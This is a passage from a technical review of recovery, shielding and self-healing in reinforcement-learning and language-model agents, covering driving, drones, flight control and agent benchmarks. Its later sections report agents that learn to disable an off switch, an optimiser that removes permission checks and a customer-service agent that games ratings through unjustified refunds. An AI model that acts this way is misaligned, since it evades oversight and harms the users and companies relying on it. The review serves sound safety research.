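In ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text commands, the main problem was invalid actions. DARC's repair ranks the commands that are currently possible and shows the model only the best 12. In AppWorld, where an agent has to use several applications, it often lacked the right procedure, so DARC supplies instructions from one source and then another. In a financial task with strict formatting rules, DARC sets how many worked examples the model receives. With the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average results were:

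| Task | No repair | Best other method | DARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 40.1% | 61.4% | 91.9% |
| AppWorld | 18.3% | 48.4% | 74.9% |
| Finance | 38.0% | 80.5% | 94.5% |

The choice of repair mattered greatly in finance, where a repair meant for another kind of failure brought accuracy down to 37.8 per cent, no better than making no repair. Refining that choice mattered less, since always giving the model two examples reached 94.25 per cent, only a quarter of a percentage point below DARC. On the harder AppWorld tasks, DARC did worse than a rival called ACE with two other language models, scoring 65.5 per cent against ACE's 74.6 per cent with one of them.

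In ALFWorld, the diagnosis helped only when combined with a suitable repair. Telling the model what kind of failure to expect left the success rate at 38.8 per cent. Recovery instructions lowered it by 0.75 percentage points when the model could see every command, and the shortlist alone raised it by 3.7 points. Together, the instructions and the shortlist raised it by 49.3 points.

DARC's fallback sequences also need a reliable sign of failure. In the tests, the benchmark's own checker determined whether to try the next repair, and for ALFWorld the researchers could reset the household to its starting state between attempts. Many real services have no such checker and no way to reset.

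### Learned repairs and fixed rules

Reinforcement learning plays little part in these repairs for language-model agents. Babu and Agrawal's supervisor follows a fixed table. DARC builds its shortlist with a hand-written scoring rule and finds its sequence of repairs by trying the possible combinations. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning only in a side experiment, training a small language model on ALFWorld. Its success rate rose from 5.8 to 10.6 per cent in a single training run.

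*VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) also relies mostly on fixed rules. A supervising program reads an agent's logs and proposes changes to its instructions and code. In the only case study, an artificial reminder agent announced success before the server had confirmed the reminder, and confirmation took 97 seconds on average. The supervisor identified the problem and proposed a fix. But its own diagnostic tool crashed in the process and had to be corrected by hand, so this was not self-healing in the sense of recovery without human repair.

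Software can also learn its repairs by trial and error. Sanabria, Dusparic and Cardozo (2024), in *Learning Recovery Strategies for Dynamic Self-healing in Reactive Systems*, let developers write the conditions that count as failure and use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning, to find a sequence of actions that ends it. The algorithm keeps a value for each action in each state and updates it after every attempt:

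Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

In a simple program that tracks a mouse pointer, where failure meant entering a forbidden area, the system detected and recovered from 55 to 92 per cent of failures. On a simulated network of connected devices, the learned repairs did about as well as those written by developers. Learning is most useful when nobody can list the repairs in advance, but it needs repeated failures to learn from. For a fault such as a missing postcode, a fixed rule takes less effort and is easier to check.

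### Testing a repair before using it

Rauba and colleagues' self-healing machine learning framework also diagnoses before it acts, but it does so each time a model's performance drops. It assigns a probability to each possible cause, whereas DARC settles on one main cause for a whole family of tasks. In their example, a model that predicts diabetes suddenly gets worse, and the system assigns a probability of 95 per cent to faulty data, 3 per cent to a real change in the patients and 2 per cent to a badly fitted model. It uses these probabilities to propose repairs, such as removing records with impossible ages and retraining the model. It then tests the repairs on recent data and adopts one only if it does better than leaving the model alone.

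The test makes false alarms less harmful. A sensitive alarm would normally cause many unnecessary repairs, but most of them would fail the comparison with doing nothing. In the researchers' version, a language model proposes both the causes and the repairs. They simulated a change in the patients and corrupted 5 per cent of the values in three columns of data at the same time. Accuracy was 44 per cent without repair, 69 per cent after ordinary retraining and 90 per cent with the diagnosed repair. This was a favourable case, since ordinary retraining does not remove corrupted values.

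Repairs to a prediction model are much easier to test than repairs to a drone's policy. Two versions of the diabetes model can make predictions for the same patients without changing who has diabetes. A flight recording, however, shows only what followed from the old policy's commands. If the repaired policy would have turned left where the old one turned right, the recording does not contain the outcome, so the controller has to test the left turn in a simulator or in flight.

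## How recovery and learning disturb each other

A recovery module and a learned policy take turns controlling the same machine. After each rescue, the policy has to continue from wherever the module left the machine. If the policy is still learning, the rescue also changes the results the policy learns from. Either effect can make a controller with recovery perform worse than the policy would alone.

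### Adding recovery to a finished policy

Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen (2026), in *CRRL*, measured the first effect in the CARLA driving simulator. Their policy steers a car using a camera and five navigation readings. They trained it with PPO to keep its lane at about 22 km/h, and the training included no rescues.

The recovery module follows hand-written rules. It takes over when the car collides, leaves the road, or stays below 0.5 km/h for more than 50 steps. It then works through a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as reversing straight back or driving forward to the left. The policy regains control once the car exceeds 5 km/h or after 30 steps, whichever comes first.

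The researchers compared four conditions:

- **A:** the original policy without recovery
- **B:** the original policy with the recovery module
- **C:** a policy retrained with recovery, using the same module as B
- **D:** the retrained policy with a module that chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest predicted collision risk

They ran each condition 20 times on a straight road, at a roundabout and at a T-junction. The table gives averages per run. The paper states the collision counts for A, and the others follow from its percentage changes and net rewards.

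| Measure and road | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, straight road | 92.39 | −44.33 | 50.68 | 34.06 |
| Reward, roundabout | 56.56 | −3.89 | 98.57 | 69.92 |
| Reward, T-junction | −47.95 | −66.67 | −4.26 | 31.69 |
| Collisions, straight road | 0.85 | 3.70 | 3.95 | 4.70 |
| Collisions, roundabout | 0.75 | 5.35 | 5.30 | 5.60 |
| Collisions, T-junction | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2.55 | 1.25 |

Adding the module to the finished policy lowered the mean reward on all three roads, with the largest fall on the straight one. The paper's text gives that fall as 45.1 per cent, but in its tables 45.1 per cent is the difference between A and C. Fatima and colleagues explain that the module moved the car and returned control to the policy, which then repeated the actions that had got the car stuck.

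On the straight road, the time spent standing still rose from 27 to 40 per cent of the run, which fits this explanation. At the roundabout it fell from 36 to 24 per cent, so the lower reward there must have another cause, probably the sevenfold increase in collisions.

### Training the policy with recovery

For C and D, the researchers started from the original weights and trained the policy for up to 2,000 more episodes with recovery active. They also built a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of events depend on one another, from driving logs. It estimated the probability that an action would lead to a failure. During recovery, the policy received an additional reward for low-risk actions:

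bonus = 0.5 × (1 − P(failure | action, state))

A manoeuvre with a 35 per cent risk earned a bonus of 0.325, and one with a 72 per cent risk earned 0.14. When the module drove the car forward, the command was 80 per cent its own output and 20 per cent the policy's. When it reversed the car, the policy contributed nothing.

The retrained policy with the ordinary module (C) received more reward than the original policy without recovery (A) at the roundabout and the T-junction, but less on the straight road. It drove further on all three roads, but collisions rose by 365 per cent on the straight road, 607 per cent at the roundabout and 155 per cent at the T-junction. Collisions rose faster than distance, from 2.4, 2.5 and 6.2 per 100 metres for A to between 10 and 11 on every road for C (mean collisions divided by mean distance).

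Fatima and colleagues attribute most of these collisions to the recovery manoeuvres rather than the retrained policy. The results on the straight road and the roundabout support this, because the original policy had nearly as many collisions there with the module. The researchers also calculated a net reward by subtracting 20 points for each extra collision. By that measure, C was better than A only at the T-junction. The training reward already included a penalty of 20 per collision, so the calculation may count collisions twice.

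It is less clear that the policy learned to cooperate with the module. At the roundabout, 9 of the 20 runs in C needed no recovery and earned 337.51 on average. The mean over all 20 was 98.57, so the other 11 must have averaged about −97. In B, six runs needed no recovery and averaged 209.57, which leaves about −95 for the other 14. The retrained policy therefore did better in runs that needed no recovery, but no better in runs where the module intervened. The runs that still needed recovery may have been the hardest, which would hide some improvement.

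There is more sign of cooperation on the straight road, where the share of recoveries that got the car back above 5 km/h rose from 30 per cent in B to 63 per cent in C. At the T-junction, that share fell from 31 to 17 per cent.

### Which differences are reliable

The fall in reward from A to B was statistically significant only on the straight road. Distance and speed fell significantly both there and at the T-junction.

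The researchers compared B and C on five measures on each of three roads, and ten of these 15 comparisons significantly favoured the retrained policy. Distance and speed improved on every road, while reward improved significantly on the straight road and at the T-junction. Collisions did not differ significantly between B and C.

They did not test C against A, which would show whether recovery with retraining is better than no recovery. The closest available comparison is D against A, and D earned significantly more reward only at the T-junction. D also differed little from C, so ranking manoeuvres by risk during use added little once the policy had been retrained.

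With 20 runs per condition, the study could easily have missed smaller effects. It also ran 60 significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so about three would be expected to reach the 5 per cent level by chance if there were no real effects. The T-junction differences between B and C are the least likely to be due to chance, since four of the five had p-values below 0.001.

Fatima and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one learning algorithm and one simulated town with fixed weather, and they consider the collision rate too high for safe use on the road. They warn that the gains may reflect adaptation to recovery rather than better driving. They did not test a policy with the same extra training but no risk bonus, so the results don't show how much the Bayesian network contributed.

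A larger experiment supports the main finding that a trained policy may work badly with a safety component that was absent during its training. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had two simulated Unitree Go2 robots race to each other's end of a small field. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers tested a safety filter, a type of shield that corrects unsafe commands before the robot carries them out.

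Adding the filter to four policies after training made all of them safer in this game, by 3 to 22 percentage points, and changed their win rates by −4.7 to +7.4 points. In a second game, where one robot attacks and the other defends, the filter lowered the win rate of three of the four policies, one of them from 68.1 to 46.0 per cent. A policy trained with the filter from the start won 76.5 per cent of its matches in the first game and 77.5 per cent in the second, more than any of the others.

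Wu and colleagues found that the policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions in some situations, so the filter had to intervene often. It still made most of the policies safer, whereas the driving module increased collisions on two of the three roads. The filter acts before a failure and takes the opponent into account, while the driving module acts after a failure and, in B and C, chose its manoeuvres without checking what was nearby.

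### How interventions distort learning

Suppose the delivery drone can approach a landing site quickly or slowly. A slow approach earns a reward of 7. A fast approach earns 10 if the recovery module doesn't intervene, but half the time it does, and the drone earns only 2.

A learner that counts the interventions as results of its choice gives the fast approach a value of

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

and chooses the slow approach. A learner that ignores the interventions values the fast approach at 10 and keeps choosing it. It then earns 6 on average instead of 7, and depends on a rescue every second time.

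Neither figure shows what would happen without the module. If each rescue prevents a crash worth −50, the fast approach without rescue is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−50) = −20. The drone cannot learn this from its own flights, because the rescues prevent the crashes that would reveal it. The value of 6 assumes that every rescue succeeds, and it falls to 3.4 if one in ten fails.

The value the drone learns depends partly on whether the controller, after a rescue, records the action that the policy proposed or the one that the module carried out. If it records "fast approach, reward 2", the rescue lowers the value of the fast approach. If it records "recovery manoeuvre, reward 2", the fast approach keeps the value of 10 from the flights without a rescue.

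### Learning as if interruptions will never happen again

Engineers sometimes want a controller to ignore interventions when it learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes for a reward of 0.6 or do the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, a person has to switch it off and bring it in, so it earns nothing. If the robot counts these interruptions, carrying a box is worth only about 0.5, and it learns to stay indoors. A more capable agent might learn to disable its off switch.

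Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. When someone orders a stop, the agent follows an interruption policy with probability θ and its own policy otherwise. They call the agent safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that any policy can be made to obey interruptions; the hard part is preventing the interruptions from changing what the agent learns.

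Q-learning meets the definition under these conditions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- Rewards are bounded, and the learning rate shrinks neither too quickly nor too slowly.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, despite the interruptions.
- Its own policy explores less and less and eventually always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

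The third condition requires the probability θ to start below 1 and approach 1 only gradually, because an agent that always obeyed a stop in a certain state would never find out what its other actions do there. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. After a million steps, or 5.6 hours at 50 steps per second, the agent would still ignore a stop order on about 7 per cent of the steps to which it applied. That would be hard to accept for a drone, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ can rise faster.

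The Sarsa algorithm differs from Q-learning in one term of the update. It uses Q(s′, a′), the value of the next action actually taken, instead of max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best next action.

Suppose the drone's fast approach first leads to a state s′ where the best action is worth 10, but half the time an interruption forces an action worth 2. With r = 0 and γ = 1, Q-learning uses the value of the best action, so it values the fast approach at 10 however often interruptions occur. Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually occurs, so its estimate averages 6 and the interruptions lower its preference for the fast approach.

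Orseau and Armstrong correct this by modifying Sarsa slightly, so that when the agent is interrupted, it updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced action. They also prove that an idealised agent, which learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be made safely interruptible.

They leave the question open for methods that adjust a policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) classifies policy-gradient methods, including PPO, as not safely interruptible in their ordinary form. The driving policy in *CRRL* is therefore a type of learner that interventions can influence, which suits its purpose.

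### Rescues and ordered stops

Orseau and Armstrong want interventions to leave the learned policy unchanged, while Fatima and colleagues use interventions to train the policy. Each aim suits different causes of intervention.

A rescue by the recovery module usually results from the agent's own error. If a drone's fast approaches keep triggering rescues, those rescues should count against the fast approaches so that the drone learns to slow down. An operator's order to stop, however, may have nothing to do with how well the drone is flying. If operators ground it whenever an air ambulance is nearby, it should not learn to avoid the hospital district or to fly where the operators' signal is weak.

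In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) show what happens when one learner treats both kinds the same way. They tested four algorithms in two small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later actions random.

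| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with its own policy's action | No | Yes |
| Sarsa, updated with the action taken | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies, which compare whole policies by total reward | Yes | No |

The algorithms that left the switch alone also failed to avoid the whisky. A drone that ignores every change to its actions would likewise have no incentive to avoid manoeuvres that damage its motors.

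Langlois and Everitt note that an algorithm can behave correctly in both cases if engineers choose how to record each kind of intervention. After a rescue, the drone's Q-learning controller could record the action it proposed, so that the rescue counts as a consequence of that action. After an ordered stop, it could record the action that was executed, so that the stop does not count as a consequence of the proposed one. This works when the intervention depends only on the state and the proposed action, but not when a supervisor inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene.

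The controller also needs information about why each intervention happened, and knowing who gave the order is not enough to determine this. An operator who stops the drone just before it hits a power line has rescued it from its own error. A practical test is whether damage would have followed without the stop, which engineers can often determine by replaying the situation in a simulator.

There is no such simple choice with PPO, because its update assumes that the policy chose every stored action. In *CRRL*, the stored actions were those the car carried out, including manoeuvres that the module had chosen. Deleting the interrupted steps would not necessarily help, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that this can introduce its own bias.

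Counting rescues also carries a risk, because an agent may find it easier to avoid triggering a rescue than to avoid the danger. Langlois and Everitt cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter. The stall rule in *CRRL* has a loophole of this kind, since a car moving at 0.6 km/h never triggers it.

Rewards during recovery can create the opposite problem by encouraging the policy to seek rescue. In *CRRL*, the policy could earn an extra 1 point per step for moving faster than 3 km/h during recovery, as well as the risk bonus. There is little sign that the policy sought rescue, because recoveries per run fell from B to C on two roads and barely changed at the roundabout.

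Some ordered stops should influence an agent's behaviour. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. It should not resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand. They suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

### Policies that come to depend on a shield

Training behind a shield can produce the dependence in the worked example. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated agent to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. Some versions had a filter that corrected unsafe movements, some received a penalty for proposing them, and some had both. The researchers then tested the policies in 1,000 random layouts:

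| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only a filter did worse, once the filter was removed, than a policy trained without any protection. The filter had prevented the collisions that would have taught the policy to keep its distance.

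The penalty removed most of this dependence by counting each correction against the proposed action. Using the filter along with the penalty raised unfiltered success by less than one further percentage point, or by about four points when random disturbances affected the movement. The filter also kept the agent from colliding during training, which matters more if training takes place on a real machine.

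A penalty does not always have this effect. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned to play a version of Snake against an opponent. When all the agents later played without a shield, those that had trained without one avoided violations better than those that had trained with one, even when the shielded agents had lost 100 points for every blocked action. The suggested reason is that the shield blocks moves well before a violation, so the agent receives its penalty far from the violation itself. The penalty in *CBF-RL* also grew with the size of the correction, which gives the learner more information than a fixed penalty.

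*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes removing the shield gradually, by lowering its probability of acting from a high initial value, so that the agent increasingly experiences the results of its own mistakes. In the drone example, letting one rescue in ten fail lowers the value of the fast approach from 6 to 3.4. Each failed rescue is a crash, so this training should take place in a simulator.

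If the shield stays in place, depending on it may do no harm. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an optimal policy trained and used with the same ideal filter gets as much reward as the best policy that is safe by itself. An ideal filter stops every action that could lead to failure and leaves all the others unchanged. The proof also assumes that the environment's behaviour does not change.

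A drone in service does not meet that last assumption, because a heavy parcel lengthens its stopping distance and makes some actions that the shield approves unsafe. A policy trained to rely on the shield may keep proposing them. Engineers who keep a shield therefore have to maintain it along with the policy and test how the policy behaves if the shield fails.

### Restoring a policy that lacks a needed adaptation

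Restored weights may not suit current conditions, as in the weakened-motor example, and they may not be adapted to the recovery module. The evidence for both problems is indirect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) trained a policy to balance a pole on a moving cart. The policy was perfectly safe in the original task, but when the task lasted longer, its probability of staying safe fell to almost zero.

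*CRRL* provides a closer comparison, although the researchers were not studying restored policies. Conditions B and C have the same recovery module, but B has the weights from before retraining, so restoring those weights in C would produce B. At the T-junction, the average distance would fall from 23.7 to 9.5 metres, and the number of recoveries would rise from 8.7 to 12.7 per run.

The controller's records could lead it to make this mistake. On the straight road, the old weights earned a reward of 92.39 without recovery, and the retrained ones earn 50.68 with it. A controller that compared only these two figures would restore the old weights, and its reward would fall to −44.33. If it treated that drop as a new fault, it might restore even older weights.

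Engineers can avoid this by saving the policy with the versions of the recovery module and shield it trained with, and restoring all three together. If the recovery module has to stay, any simulator comparison of the old and new weights should include it.

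## How optimisation can use up safety margins and destabilise adaptation

A controller can increase its return over successive fault-free flights while becoming less able to survive the next fault. It may use up capacity needed for recovery, stop producing the data needed for adaptation, or adjust the same quantity as another loop until the two start to oscillate.

### Spending the capacity that recovery needs

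Suppose a delivery drone has six rotors, each able to lift at most 10 N, and weighs 36 N with its parcel. Each rotor carries 6 N. If one fails, the other five must each lift 36/5 = 7.2 N, which is within their limit. An optimiser rewarded for carrying more cargo then raises the total weight to 54 N. Each rotor now carries 9 N and every ordinary flight succeeds, but if one failed, the other five would each have to lift 10.8 N, so the drone would fall.

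With n rotors of maximum lift F, the drone can hover without one of them only if its weight W satisfies

W ≤ (n − 1)F

The limit here is 50 N, so the last 4 N of load left the drone unable to survive a rotor failure. This calculation includes only lift. If the drone also had to stop the opposite rotor to stay balanced, the limit would be 40 N.

The drone is unlikely to learn this from its own flights. Suppose the heavier load adds 1 to the reward for each flight, a rotor fails on one flight in 10,000, and the resulting crash subtracts 20,000. Crashes then subtract an average of 2 per flight, so the heavier load lowers the average reward by 1. But there is a 90 per cent chance that no rotor fails in the first 1,000 flights, in which case the drone will have recorded only the gain. The floor in safe Bayesian optimisation would not prevent the drone from choosing the heavier load unless engineers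 applied it to spare thrust as well as to performance.

Software can lose a safety margin when an optimiser removes a check that seems redundant. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite programs that decide whether a user may perform an action, to make them more efficient. In one example, the original program checks permission before every protected action, while the optimised version stores the answer and reuses it until the user's access token changes. The researchers then changed the rules so that a user could lose permission while the token stayed the same.

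Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now allowed forbidden actions, although they had passed all the earlier tests. The original programs still worked correctly. Qwen3 Coder's optimised programs also stayed correct, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's tended to fail at permitted work rather than allow forbidden actions.

Recovery depended on how the system chose which program to run. In a second experiment with 48 optimisation histories, choosing by old test scores kept 22 unsafe programs in use, even though a correct one was available in every case. When Zhang and colleagues updated the scores under the new rules, all 48 selected programs passed the main tests, but three were unsafe on a separate set of tests. In their main study, restoring only programs that passed current tests left every final program correct and cut running costs by more than 43 per cent on average, excluding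 the cost of testing.

### Losing the data that adaptation needs

An optimiser that has found a good way of acting tends to repeat it, which gives an estimator little to work with. Take the earlier problem of telling a headwind from a weak motor. If the output is

y_t = e u_t + b + noise

then e is the motor's effectiveness, u_t the command and b the constant effect of the wind. Least squares chooses the values of e and b that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors. If the noise is independent between readings and of the command, with variance σ², the variance of the estimated effectiveness is

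Var(ê) = σ² / Σ(u_t − ū)²

where ū is the average command. The denominator measures how much the command varied.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the controller takes 100 readings. If the command alternates between 9 and 11, the sum is 100 and the standard error of ê is 0.01, so a motor at 80 per cent is easy to recognise. If the optimiser keeps the command between 9.95 and 10.05, the sum is at most 0.25 and the standard error is at least 0.2, so a motor at 80 per cent is at most one standard error from a healthy one. The controller would then need at least 40,000 readings to recover the original accuracy, which would take over 13 minutes at 50 readings per second.

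Persistent excitation, which Li and van Kampen's proof assumed, rules this out. Write the inputs to the estimate as φ_t = (u_t, 1). The data are persistently exciting if there is a window length T and a positive number a such that, in every window of T steps and for every direction v of length 1,

Σ(v · φ_t)² ≥ a

A constant command of 10 fails the test because the sum is zero in the direction (1, −10). Raising the estimated effectiveness by 0.1 and lowering the estimated wind effect by 1 leaves every prediction at that command unchanged, so more readings at the same command would not help distinguish the two effects.

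Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*, warn that weak excitation (too little variation in the commands) can impair the training of neural flight controllers, especially when one network must account for every error in the model at once. Feedback varies the commands in response to gusts, so the noise is not independent of the commands and the estimate may be biased.

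Deliberate exploration would restore the variety, but it is risky. In the three-tank experiment, informative commands pushed the levels outside their permitted range. Exploration also needs spare capacity. At 36 N, the six-rotor drone can raise a rotor's lift by 4 N to test it, but at 54 N it can add only 1 N. With a test signal a quarter of the size, it needs 16 times as many readings for the same accuracy. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) also warns that exploratory failures can persist in an agent's memories, skills and later update procedures.

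### Two loops correcting the same error

Suppose the drone is 1 metre below its target height. One loop adapts the throttle to the parcel, and a second tunes it for performance. Each measures the height error x and commands a correction of 1.2x, unaware of the other. Either loop alone leaves an error of

x_{t+1} = (1 − 1.2)x_t = −0.2x_t

which soon disappears. With both active, the drone receives the correction twice:

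x_{t+1} = (1 − 2.4)x_t = −1.4x_t

| Step | Error with one loop | Error with both loops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | −0.20 m | −1.40 m |
| 2 | 0.04 m | 1.96 m |
| 3 | −0.01 m | −2.74 m |

Each loop would pass a test on its own, because a single loop of this kind is stable for any gain between 0 and 2. When two loops with equal gains act together, each gain must be below 1 for the system to be stable. The problem nearly disappears if the second loop acts only once every ten steps, because the first loop has removed almost all the error by then.

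Loops can also interfere through their rewards. In *On the Detection of Mutual Influences and Their Consideration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rudolph, Tomforde and Hähner (2019) give the example of two robots that can move a heavy box only together, so each robot's reward for pushing depends on what the other does. They note that learning methods for self-adapting systems have mostly neglected such influences. If both robots learn at similar speeds, each learns from data collected before the other changed its behaviour.

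Mobile phone networks use self-optimising and self-healing functions side by side. Operators in Japan and the United States began to deploy them in 2009 and 2010. At night, an optimiser may switch off some base stations to save energy, while neighbouring stations extend their coverage. When a station fails, a self-healing function also adjusts the neighbouring stations to cover its area.

If a station fails, the healing function may raise a neighbour's transmission power to fill the coverage gap. If an optimiser then lowers the power to reduce interference, the gap reopens and the cycle can repeat. Sleeping stations are also part of the network's reserve, so users near a failed station may lose service until a sleeping one wakes. These examples show how conflicts could arise, but not how often they occur in working networks. Measuring that would require records of the changes both functions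 make to the same stations and the times of the faults.

### The X-15 accident

The best-known accident involving adaptive control happened on 15 November 1967, when the third X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft was destroyed and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, was killed. Its MH-96 system adjusted the gains of the flight controls automatically, while on the other two X-15s the pilot selected them. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the accident to a series of failures.

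One minute after launch, electrical arcing from a newly installed experiment disturbed the aircraft's systems. Management had not required environmental testing of such equipment because it did not count as critical to flight. Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments, and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft. Ground controllers had several signs of trouble but kept telling him the flight looked good.

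During a planned manoeuvre, the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right. Adams later switched to direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air, but did not correct the drift. One instrument had two display modes, and he apparently responded to it as if it were in the other mode. He had no backup source of reliable information at that height. His workload was extremely high, and he also forgot to switch off the MH-96. The accident board suggested that he might have been disoriented, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

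The aircraft entered a spin just under four minutes after launch. It came out after three turns and went into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth to their limits at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. Engineers already knew that it tended to oscillate near maximum gain. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation started.

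Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical disturbance triggered the accident and that the loads from the oscillation destroyed the aircraft. They judge that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had ended the mission when the malfunctions became clear. Switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the oscillation, but it might not have saved Adams, since *The X-15 3-65 Accident* reports that the accelerations had incapacitated him.

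*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That record is reassuring, although few crewed aircraft have used such systems. The accident is strong evidence that a gain-setting loop can destroy an aircraft during an emergency, although adaptation did not start the emergency in this case.

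### NASA's neural-network flights

Between 1999 and 2009, NASA and Boeing tested neural networks in flight control. The later flights used a modified F-15 fighter called the NF-15B. A conventional controller adjusted the aircraft's response to match a reference model, and a neural network changed its own weights in flight to reduce the remaining error. The network received no information about faults in the aircraft.

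Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, report the 2006 flights. The researchers simulated two kinds of failure, one that made the aircraft less stable and one that froze a movable tail surface. Two pilots flew in formation and tracked a turning aircraft, with and without the network, and rated the tendency to oscillate, with higher scores being worse. Some of the ratings were:

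| Simulated failure and task | Pilot | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced stability, formation | A | 4 | 1 |
| Tail surface frozen 2° off normal, formation | A | 2 | 1 |
| Tail surface frozen at normal position, tracking | A | 2 | 3 |
| Same failure and task, pitch only | B | 2 | 5 |
| Tail surface frozen 2° off normal, tracking, pitch only | B | 2 | 4 |

The ratings measure pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. The pilot and the controller form two feedback loops that correct the same error, and the network was changing the controller's loop during flight. That may explain the worse ratings, but the tests did not isolate the cause. The ratings are also noisy. Pilot A flew twice with the same failure and no network, and rated large corrections 6 on the first flight and 3 on the second,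 on a scale where 1 is best.

The flights also illustrate the need for varied data. The network's output depended on how aggressively the pilot manoeuvred, so before some tests the researchers added "training" manoeuvres, which were quick pitch movements in both directions. These improved pilot A's rating for precise tracking from 5 to 3 when the tail surface was frozen 4 degrees off normal, but the rating for large corrections worsened from 3 to 5 when the surface was frozen 2 degrees off.

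Compensating for the failure also used up control capacity. With the left tail surface frozen 4 degrees off, the right one had to move another 3 degrees to control pitch, and each aileron had to move more than 5.5 degrees to stop the aircraft rolling. Bomben and colleagues state that how much recovery is possible depends on how severe the failure is and how much control power is in reserve.

Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes later tests with greater instability. One measure of how close a loop is to oscillation is its phase margin, the extra delay it can tolerate, expressed as an angle. Without adaptation, increasing the simulated instability reduced this margin from 47.3 to 12.4 degrees. The network improved the stability margins, but its weights kept changing as the pilot continued to manoeuvre. It also could not increase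 the margin further once the tracking error was small enough. An optimiser that measures only performance has the same limitation.

Emami and colleagues report that later changes had brought significant improvements by 2009. Engineers changed the network's inputs to reduce their correlation, made the weights shrink slightly during updates, and adjusted the dead zones, the ranges of small error that the network ignores.

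The X-15 and NF-15B control systems adjusted gains or weights by fixed rules rather than by modern reinforcement learning. They used no reward or deliberate exploration, so their flight results can't show how often a learned policy would oscillate. A policy that changes during use is still subject to the same actuator limits, delays and shortage of varied data. Emami and colleagues also warn that fast learning can push actuators to their limits and excite motions that the model leaves out.

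### Agents that improve and become less safe

Evidence that optimisation can weaken safety is more direct for self-improving software agents. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents that improve by retraining the model, saving experience, creating tools or rearranging their steps. They call harmful changes from this process "misevolution".

In one test, a coding agent saved strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, although the model's weights had not changed. In another test, an optimiser rearranged an agent's steps to improve its performance on programming tasks, and refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The new arrangement, which looked harmless, generated three answers and combined them, but it tended to favour the most detailed answer,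 which for a harmful request could be the most dangerous.

The decline could also be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for 50 rounds, then gave an unjustified refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety collapsed. The reward measured customer satisfaction but not the cost to the company.

In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) object that the 2025 study compared agents before and after evolution without establishing that evolution caused the individual failures. They paired each evolving agent with one that could not change. Evolution raised task completion from 35.7 to 47.2 per cent. The researchers searched for safety tests that only the evolving agent would fail, so it is misleading to compare the evolving agents' 316 failures in 720 tests with the fixed agents' zero.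 Across all 3,435 attempts in that search, the evolving agents failed 32 per cent and the fixed agents 24 per cent. These rates also come from a search for failures, so the difference between them does not estimate the risk in ordinary use.

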